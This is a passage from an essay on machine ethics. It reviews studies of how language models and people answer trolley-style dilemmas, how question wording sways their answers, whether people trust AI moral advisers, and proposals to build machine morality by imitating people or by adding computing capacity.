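The two questions each participant answered also produced different results. Of the 333 people who called diverting the train impermissible, 89 nevertheless said that the agent should do it. Some may have read carelessly, and others may have meant that diverting the train was wrong but less wrong than letting four people die. An engineer who sees only one of the two answers can't tell which explanation applies.

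### What language models answer

Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they already imitate human judgement to some extent without a vote. Researchers have given them many dilemmas, but the models in the studies below are all old now.

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) compares the answers of ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with those Iranian participants gave to the same scenarios in earlier studies. Both models answered no when asked whether they would push the man off the footbridge, as did 64% of people. In another version, respondents could push the man to save five people, divert the trolley towards one worker to save three, or do nothing. Both models chose to divert the trolley, while 27% of people chose to push, 34% to divert and 39% to do nothing.

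The models' answers also depended on what was at stake. Both would take the hospital director's own son off a ventilator to save five patients' lives, but not if it only spared them a painful lung inflammation. In an intensive care scenario, they rated options for saving five patients from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral). ChatGPT-4 gave 1 and Claude gave 2 to taking organs from a comatose patient, but they gave 4 and 5 to admitting the five and leaving an elderly woman without care. These answers fit poorly with the popular idea of a machine that only counts lives. Many of the ordinary people Kahane describes, who weigh a duty to save lives against a rule against killing, might have given the same answers.

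*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* cites a 2025 report by Cheung, Maier and Lieder that language models had a stronger omission bias, or preference for doing nothing over acting, than people. The wording of yes-or-no questions also affected the models' answers. Yet when ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each option separately in the intensive care and ventilator scenarios, they rated doing nothing very low. The question format can easily change whether a model seems to favour acting or doing nothing.

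In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) cite earlier evidence that models express different moral preferences when comparing two options than when answering yes or no. Kusev and colleagues made the same change to their question in 2016. Even replacing spaces with line breaks can alter a model's output. A model could therefore help to separate the effect of the 2016 story from that of the question, since an experimenter could run all four combinations of story and question thousands of times in an afternoon. She would still need to test people to find out whether the wording affects them in the same way.

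Samway and colleagues gave 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes to more than 50 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Half of the time the models had to reason before deciding, and the other half they decided first and explained afterwards. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified their reasons as consequentialist, such as saving more lives, or deontological, such as treating everyone equally.

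| | Reasons first | Decides first |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of reasons, from −1 (all deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Saved the larger group when the sizes differed | 79% | 64% |

The researchers conclude that models lean towards deontological reasons while reasoning and towards consequentialist ones when explaining themselves afterwards. The lean is relative, because an average of 0.05 is close to an even balance. More surprisingly, the models saved the larger group more often when they gave fewer consequentialist reasons. One cause may be that they often appealed to equality when they saved more people, since someone who values every life equally has a reason to save five over one. Appeals to equality were classed as deontological, although Bentham, a utilitarian, also held that everyone counts equally.

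Models trained to reason at length saved the larger group more often than similar models without that training. For example, Llama 3.1 70B did so 74% of the time and a version trained on the output of DeepSeek R1 did so 99%, yet their balance of reasons was almost the same (−0.12 and −0.09). The engineer would miss this large difference in behaviour if she looked only at the reasons, but she would learn little from the decisions alone about how the model will handle a case with equal numbers.

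### Checking the reasons

A model's written reasoning may also have little to do with how it reached its answer, as Samway and colleagues acknowledge. *Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found none that tested whether a model's justification was the real basis for its verdict. About three quarters of the papers compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, often one from paid online workers.

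Snoswell and colleagues think this is a mistake, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions and different ways of combining their views give different results. They would rather check whether a model's verdicts stay within reasonable limits, whether it gives good reasons for them, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether its mistakes are understandable. A model that pushes and one that refuses could both pass. A model that changed its answer between the two 2016 descriptions would have to give a reason, and it would be a poor reason that the second description mentioned the five deaths twice.

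They also object that researchers nearly always select the morally relevant facts in advance, which they liken to doing 99% of the work for the model. In this respect a full description is even further from real life than a partial one. A robot on a bridge gets no text telling it that the man's body will stop the trolley. It has to notice that there is a man, and that it doesn't know whether he would stop anything. Only three of the 69 papers tested whether models can tell when they need more information. A model that can do this could have read the short footbridge text and asked what happens to the man if nobody pushes him. The experimenter would then no longer have to decide which facts to mention.

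### Whether people would trust the machine

People may not listen to a machine even if its answers are defensible. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 participants in total. In the first two, British participants read a dilemma, gave their own view and then saw advice from either a human expert or an AI system. The adviser either recommended sacrificing someone for the greater good or rejected doing so because killing is wrong.

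People trusted the AI less than the human, even when the two gave identical advice. They also trusted utilitarian advisers less when the victim's death was the means of saving others, as when someone smothers a crying baby, but more when the death was a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas into a room with one person in it. Much of this depended on whether people agreed with the advice. After allowing for agreement, Myers and Everett found that people trusted utilitarian advisers somewhat less in both kinds of dilemma.

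Participants were more surprised when the AI rejected a utilitarian option than when a human did, so they seem to expect machines to be utilitarian. They still distrusted utilitarian machines, but this expectation may reduce the distrust. In the second study, after accounting for agreement with the advice, utilitarian advice to sacrifice someone reduced trust in human advisers more than trust in the AI. Myers and Everett suggest that an artificial adviser might usefully raise options that people would hesitate to mention for fear of looking callous.

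These results complicate a policy of having machines copy the answers people give when a dilemma is fully described. Even if most people choose the push on a survey, they may distrust a machine that recommends it, possibly including some who chose the push themselves. But whether people trust advice doesn't show whether it is right. A person who refuses to push seems like a safer friend, but that is a poor reason to prefer one program for a rescue robot over another.

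Advice can also change the judgements that engineers want to copy. In a 2023 experiment that Myers and Everett describe, Krügel and colleagues showed people advice from ChatGPT about the trolley problem. How acceptable people found the footbridge sacrifice depended on the advice, regardless of whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or a human. If enough people consult such systems, later surveys will partly measure the effect of that advice, and a company that retrains its system on those surveys will partly be copying its earlier system's output.

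### The case against imitation

Kanwal and colleagues reject imitation for a different reason. If human moral judgement reflects limited time, memory and attention, a machine that copies it may also copy the effects of those limits. They think engineers should instead copy how moral reasoning improves with greater capacity, by building machines that consider more people and follow consequences further as their computing power grows.

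This policy fits the view that people refused to push in 2016 because working out the alternative took effort. A machine can easily infer that the man will live if nobody pushes him, so it doesn't need the shortcut people use to avoid that inference. It should also give the same answer to both descriptions, provided it works out the consequences. Language models often seem to respond only to the words instead.

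However, more computing power creates a problem for machines that follow absolute rules. Kanwal and colleagues point out that the further ahead such a machine looks, and the more people it considers, the more chances it has to find that a plan breaks a rule. In the extreme case, every plan is ruled out. A car with an absolute rule against any risk of killing could set off only if its search was too limited to find such a risk. Its engineers would have to soften the rule by deciding how much risk is acceptable, a moral decision they would face however much computing power the car had.

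The whole proposal has the same gap. Kanwal and colleagues assume that the machine already has information about what counts as welfare and how its actions will affect people, and then ask how it should divide its limited resources. But someone has to supply the values, and an engineer who refuses to learn them from human judgements must take them from a moral theory, which she presumably accepts because of some human judgement. They also don't test the proposal on people or on working machines. They present its implications for AI mainly as a way to diagnose failures, which is a more modest aim than replacing imitation.

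Greater capacity also makes the choice of values more important. As in Friedrich's model, more processing only brings an agent's choices closer to its own goals. A machine with plenty of computing power will therefore act on a badly chosen *k* nearly every time.
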